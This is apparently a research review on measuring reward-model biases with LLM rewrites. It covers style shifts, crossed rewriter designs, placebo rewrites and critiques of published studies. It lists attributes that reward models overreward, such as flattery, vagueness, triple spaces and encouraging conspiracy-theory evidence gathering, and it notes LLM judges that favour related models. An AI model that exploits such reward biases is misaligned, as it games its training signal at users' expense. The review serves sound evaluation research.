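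Complexity and formality raise a further difficulty because they are partly matters of style. When told to make a text more complex, GPT-4o changed "was built in 1912" to "initially constructed in 1912", and when told to simplify it, GPT-4o went back to "was built". The wordier phrase could count as complexity or as GPT-4o's idea of complex prose, and another rewriter might have used longer sentences instead. Reber and colleagues accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable and note that changing the instruction changes the attribute being studied.

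*Casual as an Anchor* (2026) reports that language models are consistently worse at making informal text formal than at making formal text informal. It attributes this to how standard datasets label casual but grammatical text, and better labels improved the results. The study measured how well models reached the intended formality, so it doesn't show how much of their own style the models left in the rewritten text.

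One way to look for a direction gap is to check whether adding and removing an attribute have equal and opposite effects. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) checks that lengthening and shortening change a reward model's internal length signal by similar amounts. The method corrects reward models by identifying the internal signals that follow attributes such as length and confidence, partly using rewrites. Because rewrites also introduce unrelated changes, it reserves a separate signal for the changes that different rewrites share.

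For rewards, however, this kind of symmetry does not rule out a direction gap. Adding the attribute changes the reward by $t + b_1$, and removing it lowers the reward by $t - b_0$. These amounts are equal when $b_1 + b_0 = 0$, but there is no direction gap only when $b_1 - b_0 = 0$. Suppose the true effect is 0.20 and the style shift is 0.10 when the rewriter adds the attribute and −0.10 when it removes it. Adding then raises the reward by 0.30 and removing lowers it by 0.30, which looks consistent, but the double-rewrite estimate is 0.40, twice the true effect.

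### When the value of a style depends on the attribute

A direction gap can arise even if the rewriter writes in the same style both times. For example, a cheerful opening may suit a positive answer but seem out of place in a negative one. If the reward model gives the opening 0.50 points in the positive answer and 0.35 in the negative one, the direction gap is 0.15, as in the worked example. This breaks the second assumption but not the first.

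GPT-4o's style may have changed the measured effect for the answer about seafood soup, where it kept its "Certainly!" when it made the text negative. ArmoRM scored the original 0.100, the positive version 0.102 and the negative version 0.051. The single-rewrite difference is only 0.002, but the double-rewrite difference is 0.052. Some of the drop may come from the clash between "Certainly!" and "disappointing". But the original is labeled negative in the dataset even though it calls the soup a "great example", so the negative version is also far more negative than the original it was supposed to match.

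Reber and colleagues describe a similar problem with neutral questions. In a question about folding clothes, "always the same size" became "annoyingly the same size" after two rewrites. Such odd wording appears when the rewriter has to add sentiment to a neutral text, and it may lower the reward in one direction only. They therefore advise using datasets in which the attribute is well defined for every text.

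When only the second assumption fails, the double-rewrite estimate correctly measures the attribute's effect on the reward for text in the rewriter's style, but this differs from the effect for text in the style of the originals. If positive sentiment raises the reward by 0.20 in reviews written by people and by 0.35 in reviews rewritten by GPT-4o, both figures are correct. The second may even be more useful to a developer who plans to train a language model with the rewards, if that model writes like GPT-4o. When the first assumption fails, the estimate can't be interpreted as the attribute's effect in either style, because the two texts being compared differ in style as well as in the attribute.

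### Who wrote the original

The style shift depends on both the style the rewriter removes and the style it introduces. Suppose a Llama-based reward model adds 0.30 points for the style that language models share and another 0.10 for Llama's own style. If the rewriter completely replaces the original's style with its own, the style shifts are as follows.

| Original written by | Rewritten by Llama | Rewritten by GPT-4o |
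|---|---|---|
| A person | +0.40 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 0 |
| Llama | 0 | −0.10 |

An unrelated rewriter can also cause an error, because its rewrites lower the reward when the original comes from the reward model's own family. For example, if the true effect is 0.20 and GPT-4o's rewrites of Llama's answers lose 0.10 in reward through the change of style, the single-rewrite estimate would be 0.10 for originals without the attribute and 0.30 for those with it. Llama would be the better rewriter for these originals, even though it is related to the reward model, because its rewrites would keep the original style.

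Malik and colleagues found a slight preference, which suggests that the family bonus is small in practice. Other differences between the original's author and the rewriter may matter more. For example, if the overrated Gemma model that Zhu and colleagues examined wrote the originals, a GPT-4o rewrite might lower the reward considerably, even if the reward model has no Gemma backbone.

Double rewriting removes the original from the comparison, but who wrote the original can still affect the result. Suppose the rewriter replaces 80% of the original's style when adding the attribute and 50% when removing it. For reviews written by people and rewritten by Llama, the shifts would be 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 and 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, a direction gap of 0.12. For Llama's answers rewritten by GPT-4o, the gap would be −0.03. If the rewriter also wrote the originals, this kind of gap disappears because there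 is no difference in style to replace.

### How much of the error comes from relatedness

Only part of the style shift depends on whether the rewriter and the reward model are related. In the worked example, suppose that switching to an equally good but unrelated rewriter would remove 0.10 of the 0.50 and 0.07 of the 0.35. The single-rewrite average would then fall by about 0.07, from 0.53 to 0.46, and the double-rewrite average by about 0.03, from 0.32 to 0.29. These drops are the effect of relatedness, and the true effect is still 0.20.

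If relatedness added 0.10 in both directions, it would not change the double-rewrite average. A reward model's preference for a related model's text therefore distorts a double-rewrite estimate only if the preference differs between adding the attribute and removing it. None of the studies of reward models and related text tested for such a difference. In this example, using an unrelated rewriter would also still leave 0.12 of the original 0.15 direction gap.

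## What have published tests used as rewriters, and what did using three show?

Published tests of reward models have mostly used a single rewriter, usually one of OpenAI's GPT models. No reward model in these tests is known to have a GPT backbone, so the rewriter and the reward model were seldom related through their weights. One study compared rewriters from three companies. In 16 of 17 cases, the attribute raised the reward with all three rewriters, but in 8 of the 17, the estimates of its effect differed by more than a point. None of the three was related to the reward model, so relatedness cannot explain the disagreement.

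In that study, *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for undesirable attributes that a reward model favors. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five habits of language models, including flattery and vagueness, in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The table compares these two studies with RATE, *RewardExplainer* and a length test from the study of typicality and reward.

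| Test | Rewriter | Reward model backbones | Author of the originals | Overlap | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reber and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | People and language models | None through weights | Second rewrite |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama 3, Gemma 2 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o was also one of three LLM judges | Second rewrite, comparison with people's choices |
| Fein and colleagues (length) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1, Qwen3, DeBERTa | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The rewriter was the backbone of two reward models | Same author for all answers |
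| *RewardExplainer* | GPT-5-mini | Llama 3, Qwen3, Mistral | Mostly the models behind UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini also graded the rewrites | Separate results for adding and removing |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast | Llama 3.1 | Six models, three of them Llama | Some originals came from the backbone; the LLM judge was a Claude model | Agreement of at least two rewriters |

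Two of the three reward models in RATE have Llama 3 in their names. Reber and colleagues do not give the backbone of the third, ArmoRM, but its public release is called ArmoRM-Llama3-8B.

### Rewriters with a second role

Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 questions for each of five attributes: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote its answer to strengthen the attribute, and then rewrote the result to weaken the attribute again. Four reward models, three LLM judges and a group of people compared the two rewrites. GPT-4o wrote both rewrites, so a constant preference for its style would cancel out.

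GPT-4o, which wrote the texts, was also one of the three judges, along with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bharadwaj and colleagues report only the judges' average, so readers can't tell whether GPT-4o judged its own texts differently from the other two. On average, the judges chose the more flattering answer in about 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If the average was 80%, GPT-4o's own rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%.

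On average, the reward models also scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%. For the answer with more jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. This suggests that the reward models overvalue length and jargon, but it doesn't separate the effects of those attributes from the effect of GPT-4o's style. If GPT-4o adds stock phrases when it lengthens an answer, the reward models may score those phrases more highly than people would.

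The second rewrites did not always reverse the first. GPT-4o had to cover more topics to make an answer vague, then choose one topic and go deeper, at about the same length, to make it specific again, so the two versions differ in content as well as vagueness. The printed instruction for undoing list structure is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a printing error, since the reward models chose the more structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, which would be surprising if both versions had kept their lists.

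The length test by Fein and colleagues has the closest relationship between rewriter and reward model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question in a set of school math problems 100 times. For each question, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect answer, averaging 171 and 184 words, and had the same model expand the correct answer to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should score the correct answer above the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

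The reward model based on DeBERTa, which is unrelated to Llama, chose the correct answer more often when that answer was long. Several newer reward models chose it less often when it was long, which Fein and colleagues attribute to training data curated to prevent a preference for long answers. Their discussion compares the old model with the new ones but doesn't compare the Llama-based models with the Qwen-based ones, and each model's accuracy appears only in a chart. The test therefore gives no clear sign that being related to Llama affected a reward model's choices. It was also poorly suited to detecting such an effect, because Llama wrote all three answers and a constant preference for its style would not change which one a reward model chose.

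In *RewardExplainer*, GPT-5-mini graded its own rewrites, which could have made the grades too generous. Wang and colleagues also used GPT-5-mini as a grader, for both its own rewrites and other models'. On a scale from 1 to 10, it gave its own rewrites an average of 9.84, Grok's 9.77 and Claude Haiku's 9.56. Haiku's average is lower partly because 10 of its 493 rewrites received the lowest grade. Without those, it would be 9.74. Any preference for its own rewrites was therefore small, although most rewrites received a 10, which left little room for a difference.

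The reward models in *RewardExplainer* gave different results with the same rewriter. Averaged over the eight explanation methods, additions succeeded more often than removals by 5.5 percentage points for the Qwen-based reward model, 3.9 for the Llama-based FsfairX and 1.5 for the Mistral-based one. FsfairX's gap might have been the largest if the GPT-4 grades in its training data had taught it to favor GPT-5-mini's style. It was not, but this is weak evidence against such an effect, because the other two may have similar links through their data.

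Scoring the same pairs with several reward models can rule out some explanations for a preference. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each of 1,000 prompts, one with the keyword "AI" and one without. The study's own reward model scored the response with the keyword higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the average reward was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without. Four external reward models more often scored the response without the keyword higher. A feature of GPT-4.1-mini's writing that every reward model scores highly could not explain these opposite results.

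### How Wang and colleagues searched for biases

Wang and colleagues examined Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Wang and colleagues defined a bias as an attribute that raises the reward but makes the response worse according to an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the judge in place of human raters, who would have cost more.

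The search covered 20 topics, such as Python debugging and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory. For each topic, language models generated prompts, and six small or mid-sized models answered them. Another language model then proposed attributes that might explain high scores, based on the answers and their rewards. GPT-5-mini added each attribute to a sample of answers. The researchers kept the attributes that best combined high reward with low approval from the judge, and had a language model propose variations on them. After five rounds, the search had tested about 320 attributes per topic.

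This process can find attributes that no one would have thought to test. On political questions, it started with spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. It then moved to repeated words, which lowered it by 0.76, and to extra spaces between words, which raised it by 0.91, before ending with triple spaces.

Wang and colleagues then validated the surviving attributes on new prompts with all three rewriters. After they manually removed duplicates and harmless attributes, 17 candidates from 7 topics remained. They tested these on a third set of prompts, again with all three rewriters.

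The rewriters were instructed to make minimal, targeted changes, to keep the length, style and tone, and to leave mistakes and harmful content alone unless the attribute required a change. The last instruction addresses a problem in RATE, where GPT-4o corrected typos without being asked. The rewriters seem to have followed the instructions well. Of the 15 pairs that Wang and colleagues print, 14 keep every word of the original and only insert text or spaces. Such light edits should leave little of the rewriter's style except in the inserted words.

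### Requiring agreement between two rewriters

The validation stage pooled the rewrites by all three models into one sample. One rewriter with a very large effect can make the pooled average significant even if the other two have almost no effect. Wang and colleagues therefore used a partial conjunction test for the final test, which checks whether an effect is present with at least two of the three rewriters.

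The test starts with a separate p-value for each rewriter, the probability of a result at least this strong if the rewrites did not raise the reward. With the three values in order from smallest to largest, the combined value is

$$p_{\text{pc}} = 2\,p_{(2)},$$

twice the middle one. The smallest value doesn't count, because it might come from the one rewriter that made a mistake. Doubling corrects for having two chances to find a second significant result among the remaining two.

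Suppose one attribute has p-values of 0.0000001, 0.03 and 0.40 across the three rewriters. The first result is overwhelming, but the combined p-value is 0.06. Another attribute, with p-values of 0.0001, 0.0002 and 0.40, has a combined p-value of 0.0004. Its best result is weaker, but the evidence from a second rewriter is much stronger. The third rewriter shows no clear effect for either attribute, but this doesn't change the combined p-values.

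Testing 17 candidates also raises the chance of a false positive, so Wang and colleagues multiplied each combined p-value by 17 and required the result to be below 0.01. The second attribute would pass with 0.0068. Their text describes a smaller correction, based on the number of candidates in the same topic, but the printed p-values match a factor of 17. The same ten candidates pass under either correction.

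One of the 17 candidates shows how much the choice of test matters. The attribute was using long bullet points instead of short, punchy lines when answering requests for TikTok ideas. It raised the reward by 6.37 points when GPT-5-mini added it, but by only 0.27 with Haiku and 0.99 with Grok. The reported intervals imply p-values of practically zero, about 0.22 and about 0.0025, respectively. Doubling the middle p-value, 0.0025, and multiplying by 17 gives about 0.09, so the attribute failed. But the average across the three rewriters, 2.54 points, is clearly significant.

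Another candidate, using vocabulary from cognitive psychology, follows the same pattern, with effects of 2.22, 0.42 and 0.24. Judging by the reported intervals, both candidates would have passed the final test if the results had been pooled. So would a third, adding notes on assumptions to code, which had smaller but more even effects (0.77, 0.56 and 0.26). The total would then have been 13 biases instead of 10.

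### Where the three rewriters disagreed

The table lists the change in reward for all 17 candidates, from smallest to largest disagreement. It assumes that Wang and colleagues print the three results in the same order as they list the rewriters. The last column shows whether the candidate passed for the reward model, the judge or both.

| Attribute | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Passed for |
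|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.88 | Reward model |
| Opens with a set sentence claiming objectivity | 1.16 | 1.33 | 1.32 | Both |
| Includes a short quotation without a citation | 1.29 | 1.24 | 1.10 | Both |
| Triple spaces between words | 1.27 | 1.20 | 1.00 | Both |
| Claims to learn continuously | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.57 | Both |
| Adds notes on assumptions to code | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.26 | Neither |
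| Explains terms in parentheses | 2.16 | 1.47 | 1.54 | Both |
| Suggests a mental health professional | 2.80 | 3.20 | 2.46 | Both |
| Praises vigilance as responsible skepticism | 0.24 | 1.05 | 0.39 | Both |
| Says what would change its view | 3.08 | 1.99 | 1.71 | Reward model |
| Adds a checklist for reporting the behavior | 2.07 | 1.77 | 0.58 | Both |
| Describes mistakes that lead to discovery | 1.87 | 1.57 | 0.12 | Both |
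| Uses terms from cognitive psychology | 2.22 | 0.42 | 0.24 | Judge |
| Encourages gathering evidence for a conspiracy theory | 1.73 | 2.08 | −0.17 | Both |
| Reports a simulated web search | 2.68 | 0.19 | 0.67 | Neither |
| Offers a silent variant of each video idea | 3.06 | 2.01 | 0.01 | Reward model |
| Uses long bullet points | 6.37 | 0.27 | 0.99 | Judge |

The rewriters agreed best when the attribute left almost no room for individual style. Their estimates for a fixed closing phrase, a fixed opening sentence and extra spaces differ by at most 0.27. For the other 14 attributes, the highest and lowest estimates are 1.70 points apart on average. This is the pattern to expect if much of the disagreement comes from each rewriter's word choice.

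Each of these estimates includes the rewriter's style shift. If two rewriters apply the attribute equally well, the difference between their estimates is the difference between their style shifts. GPT-5-mini's estimates average 2.03, Haiku's 1.31 and Grok's 0.80. The difference of 1.23 between GPT-5-mini and Grok is nearly as large as the overall average of 1.38.

However, the rewriters probably did not apply every attribute equally well. For example, Grok may have written shorter silent variants of the video ideas, or GPT-5-mini may have added more detail to the long bullet points. The disagreement of 1.23 combines such differences in content with differences in style, so it does not measure either one separately.

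The search also favored GPT-5-mini. It was the only rewriter at that stage, so an attribute could survive because GPT-5-mini tended to add something else that the reward model scored highly. Testing on new prompts removes chance results but not this side effect, which returns whenever GPT-5-mini makes the same edit. This would help explain why GPT-5-mini's estimate is the highest for 12 of the 17 attributes. Wang and colleagues separately tested seven known formatting habits, such as bold text and emojis, that had not gone through the search. For these habits, the three rewriters produced roughly similar distributions of reward differences.

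The evidence is weaker for two of the ten biases that passed. Wang and colleagues applied the test to the reward model and the judge separately, so a bias could pass even if one pair of rewriters agreed on the reward and a different pair agreed on the judge's preference. When the attribute was encouragement to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory, the reward rose with GPT-5-mini and Haiku but not with Grok. The judge preferred the rewrites to the originals in 32% of pairs with GPT-5-mini, 55% with Haiku and 11% with Grok. Only GPT-5-mini's rewrites both raised the reward and were preferred by the judge in less than half of pairs. The same is true for the other attribute, describing mistakes that lead to discovery.

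If the same two rewriters had to show both effects, eight biases would remain. Seven of these hold for each rewriter separately, with 95% intervals that exclude the no-effect value.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, may have favored Haiku's rewrites because the two models belong to the same family. Other studies have found this kind of preference in LLM judges. Over the 17 attributes, the judge preferred the rewrite to the original in 36% of pairs for Haiku, 30% for GPT-5-mini and 24% for Grok. Haiku had the highest rate for 11 attributes. But the gap is largest on conspiracy theories and unethical requests, where Haiku may have written more cautious versions that deserved better verdicts. A second judge from another family could have helped to distinguish these explanations. If there was a family preference, it made Haiku's rewrites look better than they were, which made it harder for a bias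 to pass.

### What agreement does not rule out

If three rewriters from different companies all raise the reward, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's models, but it could be a style that all three share. Suppose a reward model adds 0.50 points for the polished assistant style common to most recent models and another 0.30 for a habit found only in GPT models. An attribute with no effect would then appear to raise the reward by 0.80 points with GPT-5-mini and by 0.50 with each of the others. Given enough prompts, it would pass with all three rewriters. A shared style is plausible because classifiers that have no examples of the true author's writing often mistake one company's models for another's.

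The design does little to cancel such a style. Wang and colleagues define a bias by comparing two rewrites, one with the attribute and one without. To save money, they used the original as the version without it, reasoning that most originals lacked the attribute. The estimate therefore relies on a single rewrite in one direction and includes the full style shift. However, 33.1% of the originals already contained the praise of vigilance, and 29.7% already had long bullet points. Adding an attribute to an answer that already has it should change little, which probably makes the estimates for these two attributes too low.

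The originals were often very short, which makes it harder to change one attribute alone. One printed original is just "I can't help with that." The rewrite adds advice to consider speaking with a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. This makes the response several times as long and turns a bare refusal into one that offers help. The reward might have risen as much if the rewriter had added some other considerate sentence. All three rewriters had to make a similar addition, so their agreement on this attribute (2.80, 3.20 and 2.46) does not show which part of the addition raised the reward.

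In one of several checks on the rewrites, Wang and colleagues found that the changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation slightly above 0.5 across individual prompts, which they take as a sign of consistency. Part of that correlation may come from the calculation, because every change is measured from the same original. If three unrelated scores vary equally, subtracting one from the other two gives differences with a correlation of 0.5. The rewrites are clearly related to their originals, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that 0.5 isn't strong evidence by itself.

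In another check, a language model saw pairs of originals and rewrites and had to guess which attribute had been changed. A second model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially correct. This confirms that the intended change was usually the most noticeable one, but the rewrites may also contain smaller changes of style, which the first model was not asked to list. GPT-5-mini's quality grades may miss these changes too. The grading instructions covered unnecessary changes to length, tone and content, but a model may not flag its own usual phrasing as a change of tone.

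These objections apply least to the result for triple spaces, because adding spaces introduces no new words. But the effect still varied widely by topic in a further test on all 20 topics, from +2.37 points for conspiracy theories to −3.68 for workplace emails. An estimate from one set of prompts may therefore not apply to another, even when the rewriter's style plays almost no part.

The originals' relationship to the reward model probably made biases harder to find. Each original came from one of six equally likely models, three of which were Llama models, including the reward model's backbone. If the reward model slightly favors Llama's style, the unrelated rewriters would have lowered the reward a little, though they left most of the text unchanged. No Llama model served as a rewriter, so the three sets of estimates do not show whether a related rewriter would have produced larger effects.

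## Which controls separate the rewriter's style from the attribute?

No single control removes the whole error. Crossing rewriters with reward models from the same families measures the relatedness effect, but it doesn't remove error that a rewriter causes with every reward model. A placebo rewrite, which changes the wording but not the attribute, can remove both kinds of error if it changes the text about as much as the real rewrite does. Adjusting for likelihood and having a third model restyle the texts each remove part of the error, but may also remove part of the attribute's effect. Edits that follow a fixed rule avoid the rewriter's style completely, but they work for few attributes.

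### Crossing rewriters with reward models

A crossed design needs one rewriter and one reward model from each of two families, such as Llama and Qwen. Both rewriters change the attribute in the same originals, and both reward models score all the texts. This gives four estimates of the attribute's effect, one for each pairing of rewriter and reward model. Two of the pairings are within a family and two are across families.

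Suppose each estimate is the sum of three parts:

$$E_{ij} = t_i + s_j + k\,m_{ij}$$

$t_i$ is the true effect for reward model $i$, $s_j$ is the error that rewriter $j$ causes with any reward model, and $k$ is the relatedness effect. The indicator $m_{ij}$ is 1 if reward model $i$ and rewriter $j$ are related and 0 otherwise. The table uses invented values.

| | Llama rewriter | Qwen rewriter |
|---|---|---|
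| Llama-based reward model | 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.12 = 0.37 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 |
| Qwen-based reward model | 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.52 |

A researcher would see only the four totals. Each true effect and each rewriter term appears once among the related pairs and once among the unrelated pairs, so subtracting one sum from the other cancels them:

$$(0.37 + 0.52) - (0.35 + 0.30) = 0.24 = 2k$$

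The relatedness effect is therefore 0.12. If the rewriters add the attribute and the estimates use single rewrites, the rewards of the originals cancel too. The calculation then compares how two reward models score the same two rewrites, much as Malik and colleagues compared rankings of the same answers. With double-rewrite estimates, $k$ includes only the part of the preference that differs between adding and removing the attribute.

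A simpler approach is to average over several rewriters, which reduces the error from relatedness but doesn't remove it. For the Llama-based reward model, the average is (0.37 + 0.30)/2 = 0.335, which is 0.135 above the true effect of 0.20. This excess consists of half the relatedness effect (0.06) and the average of the two rewriter terms (0.075). Adding a third, unrelated rewriter would reduce the relatedness part to 0.04. In this example, the unrelated rewriter alone gives a more accurate estimate (0.30) than the two-rewriter average.

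Subtracting $k$ from the related estimate doesn't recover the true effect either, since it leaves 0.25 with the Llama rewriter and 0.30 with the Qwen rewriter. The four totals would be the same if both true effects were 0.10 lower and both rewriter terms 0.10 higher, so no calculation on them can separate the true effects from the rewriter terms. A style that every reward model scores highly stays in the rewriter term. Such styles may exist, because all five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested correlated most with the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

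### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that the three parts add up, which fails if the reward models use different scales. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found an average gap between good and bad responses of 10.68 points for Skywork's reward model based on Qwen3-8B, but 2.81 points for the Allen Institute's Llama-based one. Suppose there is no relatedness effect and the true effect is 0.20 for both reward models, but the second one doubles every difference. With the same rewriter terms as before, the first reward model gives 0.25 and 0.30, and the second gives 0.50 and 0.60. The formula then produces a relatedness effect of 0.025 when the true value is zero. Dividing each reward model's scores by their standard deviation on the originals should fix most of this.

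Differences in ability can also violate the assumption. If a Qwen-based reward model is better at recognizing the correct math steps that a Qwen rewriter adds, the formula will count that advantage as relatedness.

Two families are too few to reveal such problems, because some set of values fits any four estimates exactly. Three families give nine estimates and only six values to fit, which leaves three degrees of freedom for checking the assumption. A third family also helps show whether $k$ differs between families, since with two the formula gives only the average $k$.

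The reward models should share their training data, or a difference in data could look like a difference in backbone. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four suitable models, which have Llama 3 or Gemma 2 backbones and were all trained on the same version of Skywork's preference data. GPT-4o wrote all the texts, so the study fills only one column of the table. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used three rewriters with one Llama-based reward model, so their study fills one row, and none of the rewriters is related to the reward model.

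The extra rewriting takes little compute, but detecting a small relatedness effect takes many originals. If individual differences in reward have a standard deviation of 1 and the four estimates have independent errors, an 80% chance of detecting a $k$ of 0.12 requires about 540 originals. A $k$ of 0.02 would require nearly 20,000. Since the evidence so far suggests only a slight preference for related text, a null result from a small crossed study would be weak evidence that no preference exists.

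### Partial versions of the design

*RewardExplainer* crosses model families at a different step, when language models called explainers name the attributes behind a reward model's choices. The explainers come from the Qwen and Gemma families, but GPT-5-mini still does the rewriting.

The results still illustrate the calculation. One measure is how often adding the attribute raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward. On this measure, the fully trained Qwen3-8B explainer scored 1.0 percentage point higher than the Gemma explainer with the Qwen-based reward model, 1.0 point lower with the Llama-based one and the same with the Mistral-based one. Its lead with the related reward model was therefore 1.5 points larger than its average for the other two. For additions alone, its leads were 3.0, 2.2 and 4.0 points respectively, so its lead with the related model was no larger than its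 average for the other two.

Some researchers avoid using a rewriter that is related to the models they test. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write biased versions of paper reviews, product listings and job applications because it was not among the models under test, which included GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek-R1 and smaller Llama and Qwen models. This takes no extra work and should remove most of the relatedness effect, but it does not remove the rewriter term.

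*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) shows that this term can matter. The study measured how rewording a claim changes a language model's verdict. It repeated four conditions with Gemma-4-31B-it instead of gpt-oss as the rewriter, using Qwen3-VL-8B to give the verdicts. In one condition, the effect was in the same direction but smaller with Gemma. Neither rewriter belongs to the Qwen family, so the difference is unlikely to come from one being more closely related to the verdict model.

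### Placebo rewrites

In a placebo rewrite, the rewriter rewords the original without changing the attribute. The average change in reward from original to placebo measures the style shift directly. The researcher then compares the real rewrite with the placebo rather than with the original. Both texts have gone through the same rewriter once, so any constant preference the reward model has for the rewriter's style cancels out, whether or not it arises because the two models are related.

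Let $b_1$ again be the style shift when the rewriter adds the attribute, $b_0$ the shift when it removes it, and $b_p$ the shift in the placebo. The two differences are

$$\text{attribute added: } t + b_1 - b_p$$

$$\text{attribute removed: } t + b_p - b_0.$$

In the example from the discussion of double rewriting, the true effect is 0.20, the shifts are 0.50 and 0.35, and 80% of the originals lack the attribute. If the placebo shift is 0.40, the two differences are 0.30 and 0.25, and their weighted average is 0.29. This is closer to the true effect than the single-rewrite average of 0.53, and slightly closer than the double-rewrite average of 0.32, which requires the same number of rewrites.

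The result depends on how much the placebo rewrite changes the text. A rewriter with no attribute to change may return the text almost untouched, in which case the placebo shift is close to zero and the estimate returns to 0.53. If the rewriter paraphrases thoroughly and the placebo shift is 0.60, the average falls to 0.17, below the true effect. The researcher should therefore compare the edit ratios of the two kinds of rewrite and adjust the placebo instruction until they are similar.

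If the real rewrite adds text, the placebo should too. When the attribute is whether a response suggests a mental health professional, a good placebo would add a different considerate sentence of the same length. Choosing that sentence takes judgment, because it must not have an effect of its own. When the attribute is length, no placebo can add as much text without changing the attribute, so the closest substitute is a rewrite that replaces as many words as the longer version adds.

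Placebos also work well with a crossed design. In the table above, the placebo shifts for the Llama-based reward model would ideally be 0.17 with the Llama rewriter and 0.10 with the Qwen rewriter. Subtracting them from 0.37 and 0.30 gives a corrected estimate of 0.20 in both cases. The crossed design also shows how much of the correction was due to relatedness.

In *BiasReducer*, Liu and colleagues used matched control rewrites as a form of placebo for verbosity and for emojis and exclamation marks. They subtracted the change that the control rewrite caused in the reward model's hidden states from the change that the attribute rewrite caused. The reward in these models is a linear function of the hidden state, so the same subtraction would apply to the rewards. They do not name the rewriter, so it is unclear whether it was related to any of their five reward models.

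*BiasReducer* reserves a separate signal for changes that different rewrites share, which could include the rewriter's style. Without this signal, the version that corrects one attribute at a time improved accuracy slightly less on average on three bias benchmarks: 5.4 percentage points instead of 6.2, 14.7 instead of 15.7, and 5.5 instead of 6.0. But all three gains were larger without the signal for two reward models and smaller for two others, so it is hard to tell whether the signal captured the rewriter's style.

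### Paraphrase benchmarks

A paraphrase is a placebo rewrite that changes a lot of wording. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests how stable reward models are by starting with pairs of a better and a worse response and applying 28 transformations that should not change which one is better. In one transformation, Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrases the prompt and both responses. The benchmark then measures how often a reward model still scores the better response higher.

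They also trained their own reward model from a Llama 3 model, so it is related to the paraphraser. Paraphrasing lowered the reward model's accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on ordinary chat, 6.6 on difficult chat, 11.8 on safety and 4.9 on reasoning.

For a placebo test, the average change in reward is more useful than these figures, which don't measure the style shift. If a reward model gives both responses the same bonus for Llama's style, their ranking doesn't change. Wu and colleagues note that some transformations changed the rewards drastically but barely reduced accuracy.

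The benchmark could become a crossed design with little extra work. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies it to reward models built on Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, which are unrelated to the Llama paraphraser. A second set of paraphrases, written by a Gemma or Qwen model, would complete the design. A faithful paraphrase should not change the reward, so the true effect for each reward model would be about zero, and the estimates would consist almost entirely of the rewriter terms and the relatedness effect.

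Developers can also train a reward model to ignore paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective. For a response $y$ with a human score $s$ and a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$, training minimizes

$$(R(x, y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(R(x, y) - R(x, \tilde{y}))^2.$$

The second term, weighted by $\alpha = 10$, grows when the response and its paraphrase receive different rewards. The accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on safety. It hardly changed on difficult chat (6.6 to 6.4) and rose slightly on reasoning (4.9 to 5.5).

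The training lowered accuracy on the unaltered safety pairs from 84.6% to 78.9%, and on ordinary chat from 93.6% to 90.5%. Llama also wrote both the training and test paraphrases, so the reward model may have learned to ignore Llama's style in particular. The method cannot measure what an existing reward model rewards, because it produces a different reward model.

### Adjusting for likelihood

Another approach is to estimate how much of the change in reward goes along with a change in panel-relative likelihood, the measure of how typical a text is of one model compared with others. The researcher computes it for each original and rewrite, using the reward model's backbone as the model of interest, and fits

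$$R_{\text{rewrite}} - R_{\text{original}} = \tau + \gamma\,(\Delta s_{\text{rewrite}} - \Delta s_{\text{original}}) + \text{error}.$$

The intercept $\tau$ is the estimated effect for a rewrite that is no more typical of the backbone than its original. Suppose Llama's rewrites raise the reward by 0.37 on average and the panel-relative likelihood by 0.10 per byte. If each 0.10 increase in that likelihood goes with 0.12 more reward, the adjusted effect is $0.37 - 0.12 = 0.25$.

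This adjustment needs no further rewrites, and the rewriter can be a closed model such as GPT-4o because only the backbone and the panel have to supply probabilities. The panel should exclude other models from the backbone's family, since including them would cancel part of the family's style. The adjustment doesn't remove stylistic effects that this measure misses. For example, a habit that all models share mostly cancels out because it raises the likelihood under the whole panel. The reward model may also have learned to favor a style from its preference data, whether or not its backbone assigns that style a high likelihood.

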